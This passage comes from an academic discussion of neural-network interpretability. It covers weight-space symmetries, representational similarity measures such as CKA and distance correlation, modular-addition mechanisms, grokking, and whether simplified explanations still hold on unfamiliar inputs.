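$$L(\lambda\theta_A + (1-\lambda)\theta_B) - \big(\lambda L(\theta_A) + (1-\lambda)L(\theta_B)\big)$$

as $\lambda$ goes from 0 to 1. A barrier of zero means that no mixture does worse than we would expect from the two original networks.

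In 2021, Rahim Entezari and colleagues conjectured that the order of the units accounts for the barriers between separately trained networks. In *Git Re-Basin* (2022), Samuel Ainsworth and colleagues developed several ways to find the right order. One pairs units that have similar incoming and outgoing weights, and another removed the barrier between image classifiers of a modified standard design. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) summarises later evidence that mixing raw weights typically fails but often works once researchers account for symmetries.

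Reordering is not enough for transformers. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, also allowed rotations of the residual stream. These rotations don't change what the model computes, once the learned scales in the normalisation steps have been moved into neighbouring weights. They preserve distances but mix coordinates, so clusters in the residual stream are a safer basis for explanation than single coordinates. Theus and colleagues trained small image transformers on CIFAR-10 and small GPT-2-type language models, and measured the loss barrier between models trained separately on the same data.

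| Alignment | Barrier, image models | Barrier, language models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 4.35 |
| Learned, with the residual stream only reordered | 0.45 | 1.58 |
| Learned, with the residual stream rotated | 0.00 | 0.41 |

This evidence is less open to the triviality objection than a perfect match found with a non-linear translation. Every rearrangement leaves the model's function unchanged, so alignment cannot give the model an ability it lacks. However, Theus and colleagues trained the best alignments to make the mixtures perform well. A low barrier is also only indirect evidence that the parts of two models correspond, and it does not show what any part represents. The remaining barrier of 0.41 may mean that the search missed a better alignment, or that the language models differ in ways that no symmetry can remove.

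Some of those differences may still not matter for the inputs the models actually receive. A and B both compute XOR on the four inputs of the task, but they agree only on those inputs. No swap or rescaling turns one into the other, and they are different functions, because for the input (0.5, 0.5) A gives 1 and B gives 0.

Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026) study this kind of limited agreement in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*. The inputs to a layer often vary in far fewer ways than its number of units would allow, so quite different weights can produce nearly the same outputs for all of them. For example, a unit with no connection to one pixel can often recover that pixel's brightness from neighbouring pixels. Researchers have tried to remove symmetries by fixing some of a network's weights at random values, so that its units are no longer interchangeable. Bürgin and colleagues show that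 the units may remain interchangeable in practice, because each can still compute the same functions of the inputs it receives. Training assigns features to the same units in each run only if swapping the features between units would require noticeably larger weights.

Which differences an account may ignore therefore depends on the inputs it is meant to cover.

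## Being shared by different networks trained on the same task

To find what separately trained networks have in common, researchers need to compare their hidden layers without first matching units across networks. Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, proposed comparing the distances between points in each network's activation space.

### Comparing distances

One way to compare two networks is to give both the same $m$ inputs and measure the distance between every pair of activation vectors within each hidden layer. This produces two lists of $m(m-1)/2$ distances. The correlation between the lists is 1 if the two arrangements have the same shape, near 0 if they are unrelated, and negative if pairs that are close in one layer tend to be far apart in the other. The layers can have different numbers of units. Rotating, reflecting or evenly rescaling a layer doesn't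 change the correlation, but rescaling a single ReLU unit does.

The two XOR networks show how the method works.

| Pair of inputs | Distance in A | Distance in B |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 0) and (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 0) and (1, 1) | 2.24 | 0 |
| (0, 1) and (1, 0) | 0 | 1.41 |
| (0, 1) and (1, 1) | 1.41 | 1 |
| (1, 0) and (1, 1) | 1.41 | 1 |

The correlation is about −0.89 because each network merges the pair that the other keeps furthest apart. Success at the same task therefore does not guarantee a high score, so we need experiments to tell whether trained networks get one.

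Laakso and Cottrell trained networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Each sample was a series of measurements of light at different wavelengths. In the first experiment the networks had three hidden units and received the samples in one of four codings:

- The "real" coding gave 12 of the measurements as numbers between 0 and 1, using 12 input units.
- The binary coding wrote each of these measurements as an eight-digit binary number, using 96 units.
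- The Gaussian coding turned each measurement into a bump of activity across five units, using 60 in all.
- The sequential coding gave only the sample's three-digit number in the list, using one unit per digit.

Five networks were trained on each coding. Networks with the same coding but different starting weights had correlations above 0.87. Networks with the real, binary and Gaussian codings had correlations above 0.8 with one another, and somewhat lower correlations with the sequential networks.

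Some of this agreement came from the inputs. Distances between samples in the real and Gaussian codings already had a correlation of nearly 1, so we would expect networks trained on them to resemble each other. The binary coding is better evidence, because its correlation with the other two was only about 0.6 at the input. The sequential coding was almost uncorrelated with the rest, but the samples were listed in order of colour, so a sample's number revealed much about the right answer.

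A second experiment varied the hidden layer from 1 to 10 units. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn the task. Among the others, the average correlation between networks of different sizes was 0.93 with either of the two codings. The hidden layers' average correlation with the inputs was only 0.23 for the real coding and 0.33 for the sequential one, so they had not simply copied the arrangement of the inputs. But the correlation between networks with different codings was only about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell thought shorter training was the most likely reason.

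They published a longer version in 2000. According to Shea, they rank the pairs of samples in each network from closest to furthest apart, then compare the rankings using a statistic called Guttman's point alienation. (Shea mistakenly calls it "Guzman" in the thesis.) Shea reports that all the networks with at least three hidden units arranged the samples similarly. The 1998 figures strongly support this for networks with different numbers of hidden units, but less so for networks with different input codings.

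### Whether layers of different sizes can share content

The experiments were a reply to a philosophical objection to Paul Churchland's theory that a representation's content depends on its position in activation space. In early versions of the theory, each axis stood for a property, and a point's coordinates showed how much of each property the network represented its input as having. Fodor and Lepore objected in 1992 that two people could then share a concept only if their spaces had the same axes with the same meanings. Since no two brains have matching neurons, they argued, Churchland would first need to explain what makes two axes mean the same thing, and sameness of meaning was what his theory was supposed to explain.

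Churchland changed the theory in 1998. A point's content now depended on its position relative to other points with content, and on its causal relations to features of the world. Churchland adopted Laakso and Cottrell's method as a measure of similarity of content, and also suggested another. If $d_i$ and $d'_i$ are corresponding distances between the average points for each category in two networks, their similarity is

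$$1 - \text{average of } \frac{|d_i - d'_i|}{d_i + d'_i}.$$

This formula is sensitive to overall size. If every distance in the second network is twice the corresponding distance in the first, the similarity is 0.67, even though the arrangements have the same shape. Townsend found that the two measures can give conflicting results, and preferred the correlation.

Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, replied that Churchland had confused two kinds of space. The axes of a neural space are neurons, while the axes of a semantic space are properties that someone can attribute to things. A method for matching brain states across brains of different sizes therefore does not necessarily match their contents. Suppose one person thinks of rocks only as hard or soft, black or white, and heavy or light. Another agrees about all of these but also thinks of things as more or less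 animate, and believes rocks are more animate than turtles. The two agree on every dimension they share, but it seems wrong to say they have similar concepts of a rock.

Shea answers that this objection assumes that each hidden unit stands for a property, so that adding a unit adds a property. If the vehicles are clusters, a layer of three units and a layer of ten can sort the samples into the same groups, and the groups can have the same contents. An extra unit may only change how the network forms those groups.

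Fodor and Lepore also argued that similarity of content could not replace sameness of content. If Nixon were in a coma on his deathbed, his state would be similar to being dead, but that would not make "Nixon is dead" true. Shea agrees that it makes no sense to speak of similar contents if contents can never be the same. But on the cluster theory they can be the same, since two clusters have the same content whenever the rule for assigning contents gives them the same property.

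For this reason, Shea treats a high score on the distance test as sufficient but not necessary for shared content. Two networks might both have clusters for red, orange and blue, with orange near red in one and near blue in the other. The clusters would have the same contents, but the networks would score badly on the test. The philosopher Francisco Calvo Garzón criticised the test for missing such cases. Shea accepts this criticism but argues that the arrangement of the points still matters, because the distances between them determine what the clusters are.

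The claim that a high score is sufficient needs more qualification than Shea gives it. Shea already requires the networks to have clusters and to give the same outputs for the same samples. But in the earlier example of photographs where morning light always went with a tank, one network might respond to the tanks and another to the light, yet both could have the same hidden-layer arrangement and the same outputs on those photographs. A perfect score is evidence of shared content only if the samples include cases that separate the candidate properties, such as a tank in the afternoon.

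Neuroscientists face the same difficulty with *representational similarity analysis*, a method they often use. It tabulates how much a system's responses to each pair of stimuli differ, then compares the tables from different systems, much as Laakso and Cottrell compared lists of distances. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that mistaken conclusions about mechanism drawn from such comparisons could explain why findings conflict on whether deep networks see as primates do.

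### Face networks that agree on less than they seem to

A single score for a whole layer can also hide which parts of the arrangement two networks share. Townsend trained networks to recognise individual people in photographs from the CAFE set, which has 8 pictures of each of 10 people, and the Yale set, which has 11 pictures of each of 15 people. For each set, Townsend trained 20 networks with 80 hidden units and 105 networks with 5 to 25 hidden units. The networks correctly classified 91 to 99% of the withheld test photographs.

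Townsend then applied the distance test to all the photographs, to the average points for each person, and to the different photographs of each person. The table gives the average correlation between pairs of networks.

| Distances compared | CAFE, 80 units | Yale, 80 units | CAFE, 5–25 units | Yale, 5–25 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between all photographs | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Between the averages for each person | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
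| Between photographs of the same person | 0.66 | 0.87 | below 0.1 | 0.23 |

The smaller networks look similar by the original test, but the distances between people hardly match from one network to another, and the distances between pictures of the same person match only a little. The networks most likely look similar because every successful network should usually place two pictures of the same person closer together than pictures of different people, which is enough to produce a high correlation.

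A rough calculation shows how easily this can happen. In the CAFE set, 280 of the 3,160 pairs of photographs show the same person. Suppose two networks agree only in placing these pairs closer together than the rest, and all other variation in their distances is unrelated. The correlation between the two networks' distances would still be 0.83 if the standard deviation of that other variation were about 13% of the difference between the average distance for same-person pairs and the average for the rest.

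These results suit Shea's theory better than Churchland's. The smaller networks have little content in common if content depends on how categories are arranged, as Churchland holds, but may have a lot in common if it depends on which samples fall in which cluster, as Shea holds. However, the shared clusters correspond to people, whom the output units already distinguish, so they add little to a description of the smaller networks' inputs and outputs.

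However, the correlation could be as low as 0.07 even if the networks arranged people in nearly the same way. If the averages for all the people were about equally far apart in every network, as the class averages are under neural collapse, the remaining small differences could be mostly noise. Some of the higher agreement among the 80-unit networks may also have come from the photographs and not from training, because a wide layer with random weights roughly preserves the distances among its inputs. A comparison with untrained networks would help to separate the two.

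### Centred kernel alignment

Researchers have since proposed dozens of measures of similarity between layers. One of the most widely used is *centred kernel alignment*, or CKA, which Simon Kornblith and colleagues recommended in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). Put the activity of one layer in a matrix $X$, with a row for each input and a column for each unit, and subtract each column's average so that it averages 0. Do the same for the other layer to get $Y$. Then

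$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert},$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The top is large when units in one layer vary together with units in the other. The bottom adjusts for how much each layer varies by itself. A score of 1 means that the layers have the same arrangement apart from rotation, reflection and overall size, and 0 means that no unit in one layer has any linear relation to a unit in the other. For the XOR networks A and B the score is 0.04.

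Kornblith and colleagues tested the similarity measure CKA on ten image networks that differed only in their random starting weights. For a given layer in one network, CKA was nearly always highest for the corresponding layer in another, while several older measures usually failed to identify that layer. Separately trained networks of the same design evidently have something in common at each layer.

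A high score can still mislead, partly because CKA gives most weight to the directions in which activity varies most. Suppose that two layers each vary in ten directions, with a variance of 10 in one direction and 1 in each of the other nine. If the layers share only the high-variance direction, the score is $100/109$, or about 0.92. The nine unrelated directions barely affect the score, although the network may depend on them.

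Wide layers also get high CKA scores by chance. If two layers of $p$ units have unrelated random activity, their expected score on $n$ inputs is roughly $p/(p+n)$. With 900 units and 100 inputs, this is 0.9. In such a wide space, random points are all nearly the same distance apart, so any two random arrangements look alike. Statisticians have developed versions of CKA that correct for this, but not every study uses them.

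MohammadReza Davari and colleagues showed in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (2023) that changes that hardly affect what the network does can also alter the score. For instance, moving some of the points far from the rest can change the score greatly, even if a straight boundary still separates the classes just as well.

Brown and Farivar argue in *The topology of representational geometry* that comparing distances pair by pair cannot capture the shape of a representational space. They use topology, the study of features such as loops and holes, to do so. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* suggests that one measure cannot be expected to quantify similarity for every purpose. To apply the sharing criterion, researchers should at least compare the trained networks with untrained ones and with chance, and should say which aspect of the arrangement their measure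 detects.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as models improve, their internal representations become more alike, even if the models have different designs and handle different kinds of data. They suggested that this happens because images and text are both produced by the same underlying reality, and the models are converging on a statistical model of it. The name refers to Plato's idea that the things we perceive are like shadows of a more fundamental reality.

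The main measure in "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" is how many nearest neighbours two models share. An image goes into a vision model and its caption into a language model, and the neighbours are the other examples whose representations are closest in each model. Better language models tended to share more neighbours with vision models, although nobody had trained the two together.

Huh and colleagues offered three reasons to expect this. First, fewer arrangements suit many tasks than suit one, so training on more tasks leaves fewer options. Second, larger models are more likely to find the best arrangement, if there is one. Third, training tends to favour simple solutions. They also acknowledged that the agreement was limited. The highest scores between vision and language models were about 0.16 out of 1, which is well above chance but means that most of an input's nearest neighbours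 in one model were not among its nearest neighbours in the other.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger and colleagues, 2026) argues that common measures of alignment can rise with model size even if the models have no more in common, because larger models have more opportunities for chance agreement. *The Concept of Representation in ML* reports that many of the earlier alignment effects disappeared when the researchers corrected for this. Some local agreement remained, meaning roughly that models still tend to agree about which examples are close neighbours. Gröger and colleagues call this more modest view "Aristotelian".

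A separate objection, from *The Concept of Representation in ML*, is that even if two models had exactly the same arrangement of points, this would not settle whether a given state represents dogs, the appearance of dogs, or whatever else tends to cause that state. The paper argues that to justify a claim about content, we also need to identify the vehicles and explain how the rest of the model uses them. Researchers were still divided over the hypothesis when Quanta Magazine reported on the debate in January 2026.

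The remaining evidence for the sharing criterion is useful but weak. It suggests that very different models can share some neighbourhoods, and so perhaps some clusters. But these models did not all learn the same task, and the neighbours they do not share could matter just as much to how each one works.

### Equal behaviour with different internals

There is also direct evidence that networks can behave alike while working with different internal arrangements. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied linear networks, which have no activation function. With one hidden layer, such a network computes $y = W_2W_1x$, and its hidden activity is $h = W_1x$. For any invertible matrix $G$,

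$$(W_2G^{-1})(GW_1)x = W_2W_1x.$$

The network on the left gives exactly the same outputs, but its hidden activity is $Gh$, which can be a stretched and sheared version of $h$. Distances within the hidden layer are therefore very weak evidence about the function. Conversely, two networks with the same hidden activity can have different output weights and so behave differently.

Braun and colleagues then found that networks were forced to adopt an arrangement that suits the task when they had to resist noise in their weights. Performing well on new inputs or resisting noise in the inputs was not enough. Random errors in $W_2$ do more damage when hidden activity is large, and random errors in $W_1$ do more damage when the weights in $W_2$ are large. A network that must limit both kinds of damage has to balance them, and this fixes the distances in its hidden layer.

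Linear networks are an extreme case, because a ReLU or sigmoid layer does not allow every such change. But Braun and colleagues also found the mismatch in simulations of nonlinear networks. Their result may help explain why trained networks resemble one another more than they mathematically have to. Ordinary training adds randomness and often penalises large weights, so it may favour the balanced arrangements. If so, part of what the networks share comes from the training method rather than the task.

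Under suitable conditions, two language models of a common type that assign exactly the same probabilities to every possible next token must have the same final hidden activity, apart from a linear transformation. But real models only come close to agreeing, and Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that a small difference between models' probabilities, by a standard measure, does not guarantee similar representations. For example, chances of one in a million and one in a billion are almost the same by that measure, but the hidden activity behind them can be very different.

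Akarsh Kumar and colleagues gave a more visual example in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025). They used small networks that draw a picture by computing each pixel's colour from its position. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors "bred" pictures by choosing which ones to vary further. Kumar and colleagues trained others by gradient descent to reproduce the same pictures, such as a skull. Each hidden unit has a value at every pixel position, so they could display its whole behaviour as a picture.

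The two networks produced nearly identical outputs, but their hidden units differed. In the bred network, units corresponded to recognisable regularities such as the skull's symmetry, and changing a single weight could open or close the skull's mouth while leaving the rest intact. In the trained network, similar changes tended to distort the picture in disorderly ways. Kumar and colleagues say the trained network has a *fractured entangled representation*, meaning that it handles one regularity in several separate pieces and mixes unrelated ones together.

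The comparison shows that two networks can agree on every output and still be organised differently inside. One of these networks had a very unusual history, so the comparison does not show that two networks trained in the same way will differ as much. Reproducing a single picture is also an odd task, because a network can be trained on every pixel, which leaves no new inputs to test it on.

### Adding numbers on a circle

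To find out whether networks share a mechanism, and not only an arrangement of points, researchers need a task whose solutions they can fully analyze. One such task is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2 because 14 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 12. Experiments usually use a prime number $p$ instead of 12.

Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer does this in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). The network in effect places each number $a$ on a circle at the angle $\omega a$, where $\omega = 2\pi k/p$ and $k$ is a whole number, the *frequency*. It then combines the positions of $a$ and $b$ using the identities taught in school trigonometry, such as

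$$\cos\omega(a+b) = \cos\omega a\cos\omega b - \sin\omega a\sin\omega b.$$

Finally, it gives each possible answer $c$ a score proportional to $\cos\omega(a+b-c)$, which is highest when $c$ is the right answer. A single frequency gives nearby answers almost the same score, so the network adds the scores from several frequencies. Only the right answer gets a high score at every frequency.

Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found a second method. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), they call the method above the "clock" and the other the "pizza", which averages the positions of the two numbers instead of multiplying their coordinates. On an ordinary clock face, with angles measured from 12, the two methods find 9 + 5 as follows.

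| Step | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| Place the numbers | 9 is at 270° and 5 at 150° | The same |
| Combine them | Add the angles: 420°, which is the same as 60° | Take the midpoint, which lies in the direction 210° |
| Read the answer | 60° is 2 o'clock | Double the angle: 420°, or 60°, which is 2 o'clock |

The midpoint is not always so helpful. Numbers on opposite sides of the circle, such as 10 and 4, have their midpoint at the centre, which has no direction. The pizza method therefore gives each answer a score proportional to

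$$\left|\cos\frac{\omega(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\omega(a+b-c).$$

The extra factor, which measures how far the midpoint is from the centre, is small when $a$ and $b$ are nearly opposite. Other frequencies make up for this. With $p = 59$, two numbers 29 apart have a factor of only 0.03 at frequency 1 but almost 1 at frequency 2.

Zhong and colleagues used this difference to test which method a network had learned. In a pizza network, the score for the right answer should depend on how far apart the two numbers are, but in a clock network it should not. Transformers with ordinary attention behaved more like clocks. When they forced attention to treat both numbers equally, so that it could add information about them but not multiply it, the networks behaved more like pizzas. Gradually changing the strength of attention produced a fairly sharp switch between the two. Some networks seemed to combine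 several imperfect methods.

Both kinds of network placed numbers on circles in the same way, so a researcher who looked only at that stage would have missed the difference between them. A measure of similarity between layers can likewise detect a real resemblance at one stage of a computation even when the next stage differs.

Gavin McCracken and colleagues argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) that the two methods are versions of one scheme. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which is about identifying a number from its remainders. Several numbers from 0 to 14 leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, and several leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 5, but only 8 does both.

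A prime such as 59 has no smaller factors to divide by, so a network can only approximate this. At each frequency, a hidden unit responds to numbers in roughly the same part of the circle, which substitutes for sharing a remainder. Each frequency narrows down the answer, and a few together leave one strong candidate. McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in transformers and in simpler feedforward networks. They also predicted from theory, and confirmed in experiments, that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of $p$ in networks with more than one hidden layer or with trainable input codes.

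Both papers can be right, because Zhong and colleagues describe how a network combines two numbers at each frequency, while McCracken and colleagues describe how it uses several frequencies to determine its answer. The second description is more general and omits the difference between multiplying and averaging, but its claims about the hidden units are still falsifiable.

| Description | Networks it covers |
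|---|---|
| The exact weights | One network and its copies |
| The particular frequencies used | Runs that happened to settle on the same ones |
| The clock or the pizza | Networks that combine the numbers in that way |
| Combining several approximate remainders | The trained networks of all the types that McCracken and colleagues studied |
| Giving correct sums | Every successful network |

The last description is too broad to explain anything, because it is true even of a network that looks up the answer using 3,481 hidden units, one for each pair of numbers from 0 to 58. That network does not combine approximate remainders, so the more general scheme is a substantive claim about how trained networks work, not just another way of saying that they succeed.

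### Whether a property must actually be shared

Whether these networks share a mechanism therefore depends on the level of description. The sharing criterion cannot require every successful network to have a property, because that would exclude the clock method, which is a good explanation of the networks that use it. But requiring only that some other network could have the property would exclude almost no properties, because reordering the units of the first network produces a second one with the same property.

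The word "may" is best understood as requiring a description of the property that could apply to separately trained networks. Which networks actually have the property is a separate question, and it determines how much the property can explain. The clock method explains only why clock networks succeed, whereas the use of several circles can help explain why both clock and pizza networks succeed.

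Networks that succeed at the same task may sometimes share no representation that explains their success. The XOR networks A and B have no informative grouping of the inputs in common, and the best account of them may be two separate explanations. Even then, their common success would not be a coincidence, because someone chose the weights of both to give the right answers. Training likewise adjusts a network until its errors are small, whatever mechanism results. The sceptic can accept this, but it explains only why the networks do well on the examples used to select them and leaves open why they should do well on any others.

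## Explaining correct performance on new inputs

Networks that do equally well on the training examples can give different outputs for other inputs. For example, suppose a unit multiplies each of its two inputs by a weight and adds the results. If its only training example is the input (1, 1), with 2 as the right answer, any two weights that add up to 2 fit perfectly. But for the new input (2, 0), weights of 1 and 1 give 2, weights of 2 and 0 give 4, and weights of 0 and 2 give 0.

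### What there is to explain

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers who explain a network want to explain how, and in which ways, it generalises. This covers several questions. NETtalk, for example, got 78% of phonemes right on 439 words of speech from outside its training data. We might ask why it did so much better than chance, or why it got those particular phonemes right and the others wrong. "It learned some general facts about English spelling" is a fair explanation of why it beat chance, but we can't use it to predict which words it would get right.

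Some new inputs are more unfamiliar than others. Shea requires only that the codes for new inputs differ from those in the training set. The 439 words meet this requirement, though they came from the same child as the training text. The full dictionary was probably a harder test for the version of NETtalk trained on 1,000 common words, since rarer words may follow different patterns. A list of chemical names would be harder still. Researchers call inputs *in-distribution* if they come from the same source as the training data and *out-of-distribution* if they are of a different kind, though there is no sharp line between them.

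An explanation can hold for one range of inputs and not for another. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition of *explanatory faithfulness* requires the steps of an explanation to match the network's intermediate activity, not only its outputs, over a given distribution of inputs. A faithful explanation of how NETtalk pronounces common words might therefore be unfaithful for chemical names.

Shea uses the story of the tank network to illustrate how we explain failures. It works well as an illustration because one property, the morning light, would explain both the network's success on the original photographs and its failure on later ones. But the story's origin is doubtful, and it is not evidence about real networks. Shea's source is a 1993 book by the philosopher Andy Clark, and without a published experiment nobody can check how the Stanford Research Institute researchers found out what the network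 was responding to.

### Networks that fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues showed that a network's success on its training data does little to explain its success on new inputs. They gave every training picture in CIFAR-10 a random label and trained standard image classifiers on the result. The networks learned the labels almost perfectly, even though the labels contained nothing that could help with new pictures. The table compares these networks with others trained on the true labels. None of them used random cropping of the pictures or *weight decay* (continually shrinking the weights), which are both common precautions against overfitting.

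| Network | True labels: training pictures | True labels: new pictures | Random labels: training pictures | Random labels: new pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |

With ten categories, guessing would get 10% right. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network learned 95.2% of a million random labels drawn from 1,000 categories. Networks also learned labels for pictures made of random noise.

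The sceptic is therefore right about the capacity of these networks. We could reply that NETtalk was too small to hold a copy of its dictionary, but we can't say the same of these networks and their training data. Zhang and colleagues proved that a simple ReLU network with $2n + d$ weights can assign any labels to $n$ inputs of $d$ numbers each. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures, that comes to about 103,000 weights, and the small Inception has 1.6 million.

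But the experiment also counts against the sceptic's explanation. The architecture and training procedure were the same for true and random labels, and training succeeded both times, so these facts cannot by themselves explain why only the networks trained on true labels did well on new pictures. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) considers a natural reply, which distinguishes nominal capacity (what an architecture could fit with some choice of weights) from effective capacity (what the training procedure can reach). Success on new pictures would be less surprising if training could reach only simple functions, but training also reached the random labellings, so effective capacity must be large too.

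The experiment suggests that an account of a network's internals is not enough to explain generalisation if it is equally true of networks trained on random labels.

### Comparing networks that generalise with networks that memorise

In *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) compared five networks trained on CIFAR-10 with true labels to five trained with random labels. Networks in the same group had the same training images and labels but different starting weights. All ten fitted their training data almost perfectly.

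To compare two layers, they used canonical correlation analysis. This method finds a weighted sum of the units in one layer and a weighted sum of the units in the other that rise and fall together as closely as possible across the inputs. It then finds another such pair, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. If $\rho_i$ is the correlation for pair $i$, the distance between the layers is

$$1 - \sum_i \alpha_i \rho_i,$$

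where the weights $\alpha_i$ add up to 1 and are larger for pairs that account for more of the layer's activity.

In the early layers, the networks were about equally similar whatever labels they were trained on. In the later layers, the generalising networks were much more alike than the memorising ones, which differed from one another as much as from the generalising networks. At the output, the networks within each group agreed on the training pictures, but only the generalising networks agreed on new ones.

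Comparing networks that generalise with networks that memorise tests the sharing and generalisation criteria together, and the result is encouraging. Morcos and colleagues suggest that the early layers of all the networks contain similar edge detectors. These detectors cannot be enough to explain success on new pictures, because the memorising networks have them too. Whatever the generalising networks share in their later layers is a better candidate for the explanation.

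It is still only a candidate, because we cannot tell from the distance what the shared activity represents or whether the networks use it. The distance also stays the same when a layer is reversibly stretched, but stretching can change the clusters, so two layers can be close without sharing clusters. Even the generalising networks were far from identical in their later layers.

Morcos and colleagues also varied the width of the networks. Wider networks were more alike and did better on test pictures, and the correlation between test accuracy and the distance between networks was −0.96. Similarity may therefore be a good predictor of how well a group of networks generalises, but width could be responsible for both the similarity and the accuracy.

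### Delayed generalisation

A single network can also memorise first and generalise much later, a pattern called *grokking*. This allows a closer comparison because the architecture and training data stay the same throughout. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied grokking in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, which described the clock method for modular addition. They trained a small transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums for $p = 113$ and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training sum right but did badly on the others until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%.

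The finished network used five frequencies. Removing any one of them from its output scores greatly increased the error, while removing everything except these five reduced it by 70%. Nanda and colleagues then measured the network's error at earlier stages of training in two ways. The *restricted loss* is the error when only the five frequencies remain in the scores, and the *excluded loss* is the error on the training sums when those five are removed from the scores.

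| Passes through the data | Training error | Test error | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Low | High | Starts to fall | Rises |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Low | Falls suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The network's results on the training sums hardly changed in this period, but the rise in excluded loss shows that they came to depend on the five frequencies. The network was using the new method on the training sums before it could do new sums. According to Nanda and colleagues, test accuracy rose only when weight decay removed what remained of the memorised solution. This fits Shea's idea that a network succeeds on new inputs by performing the same operations on them as on training inputs.

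However, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that researchers typically derive these measures from the finished network and then apply them to earlier stages of training. Nanda and colleagues needed to know the five frequencies before they could apply theirs, and they acknowledge that they cannot predict when accuracy will rise.

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, used a measure based on the task rather than on the finished network. For each hidden unit, they averaged the activity over all pairs of numbers with the same sum. Their *Fourier fraction* is

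$$\frac{\text{variance of these averages, added over all units}}{\text{variance of the activity itself, added over all units}}.$$

The score is 1 if every unit responds only to the sum, and 0 if the averages are the same for every sum. Even an idealised network for this task, with hidden units that square their inputs, scores only 0.4.

They trained 20 networks with 512 hidden ReLU units on sums with $p = 31$. Between updates 4,500 and 12,000, a period chosen before the runs, every network got all its training sums right and its training error varied by less than 8%. Meanwhile, the Fourier fraction rose from about 0.02 to 0.12, and accuracy on new sums rose from zero to above 90%. Unusually, each training step had a fixed length however small the gradient was, so other networks may not behave the same way.

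Kumar and Sankaranarayanan also fitted a separate set of output weights to the hidden activity at each stage, using only the training sums. These weights gave 90% accuracy on new sums more than 3,000 updates before the network's own output weights did. For a time, the hidden layer contained what was needed to answer new sums, but the network's own output weights did not use it properly. Someone who examined only the hidden layer could have credited the network with an ability it did not yet have.

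### Simplified descriptions on unfamiliar inputs

In modular addition, the new sums combine familiar numbers, and the trained network gets nearly all of them right. Other tasks are harder tests. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small transformers on strings of nested brackets, such as ([]){}, with 20 types of bracket. The models had to predict closing brackets that came at least ten places after their opening brackets. They became almost perfect on new arrangements of brackets, but were right about 75% of the time on strings nested more deeply than any in training.

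Friedman and colleagues then simplified the queries and keys in the second attention layer. One version replaced each query and key with the nearest cluster centre found by k-means. This is close to Shea's radical proposal, which treats all the points in a cluster as one type. Another version kept only the directions in which the queries and keys varied most. Four directions were enough to reproduce nearly 100% of the original model's predictions on familiar arrangements. On unfamiliar arrangements and depths, the predictions of both kinds of simplified model matched the original's less well, and judging the original by them would tend to underestimate how well it generalised.

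An account of a network's vehicles can therefore fit its behaviour on familiar inputs almost perfectly and still omit something the network relies on for new ones. One possible reason is that the most important differences in activity are not always the largest. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes a small network that computes an easy feature and a hard one. Keeping only the two directions in which its activity varies most preserves the easy feature perfectly but leaves accuracy on the hard one at chance. Recovering the hard feature takes at least four directions.

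These results do not refute the cluster proposal. Friedman and colleagues found their clusters using activity from 1,000 training strings, and they suggest that including deeper strings might have helped. Raw distances between queries are also partly arbitrary, so a better measure of distance might have produced better clusters. But the experiment gives anyone who proposes clusters as vehicles a good test, which is to replace the activity with the cluster centres and see whether the network still behaves the same way on new inputs.

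Simplification can also make a network look better than it is. In trained models, the second layer directs nearly all its attention to the most recent unmatched bracket. Friedman and colleagues replaced this with attention to only the highest-scoring position. The change made little difference except on more deeply nested strings, where the simplified model did slightly better than the original. An explanation that treated attention as all-or-nothing would fail to account for some of the original model's mistakes.

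The analysis did help to explain other mistakes. When the model attended to the wrong bracket, that bracket was often two levels too deep or too shallow. One of the main directions in the queries and keys distinguished odd depths from even ones, so a bracket two levels away was easier to confuse with the right one than a bracket one level away. Unlike the tank story, this is a documented case of a network's internal organisation helping to explain its errors.

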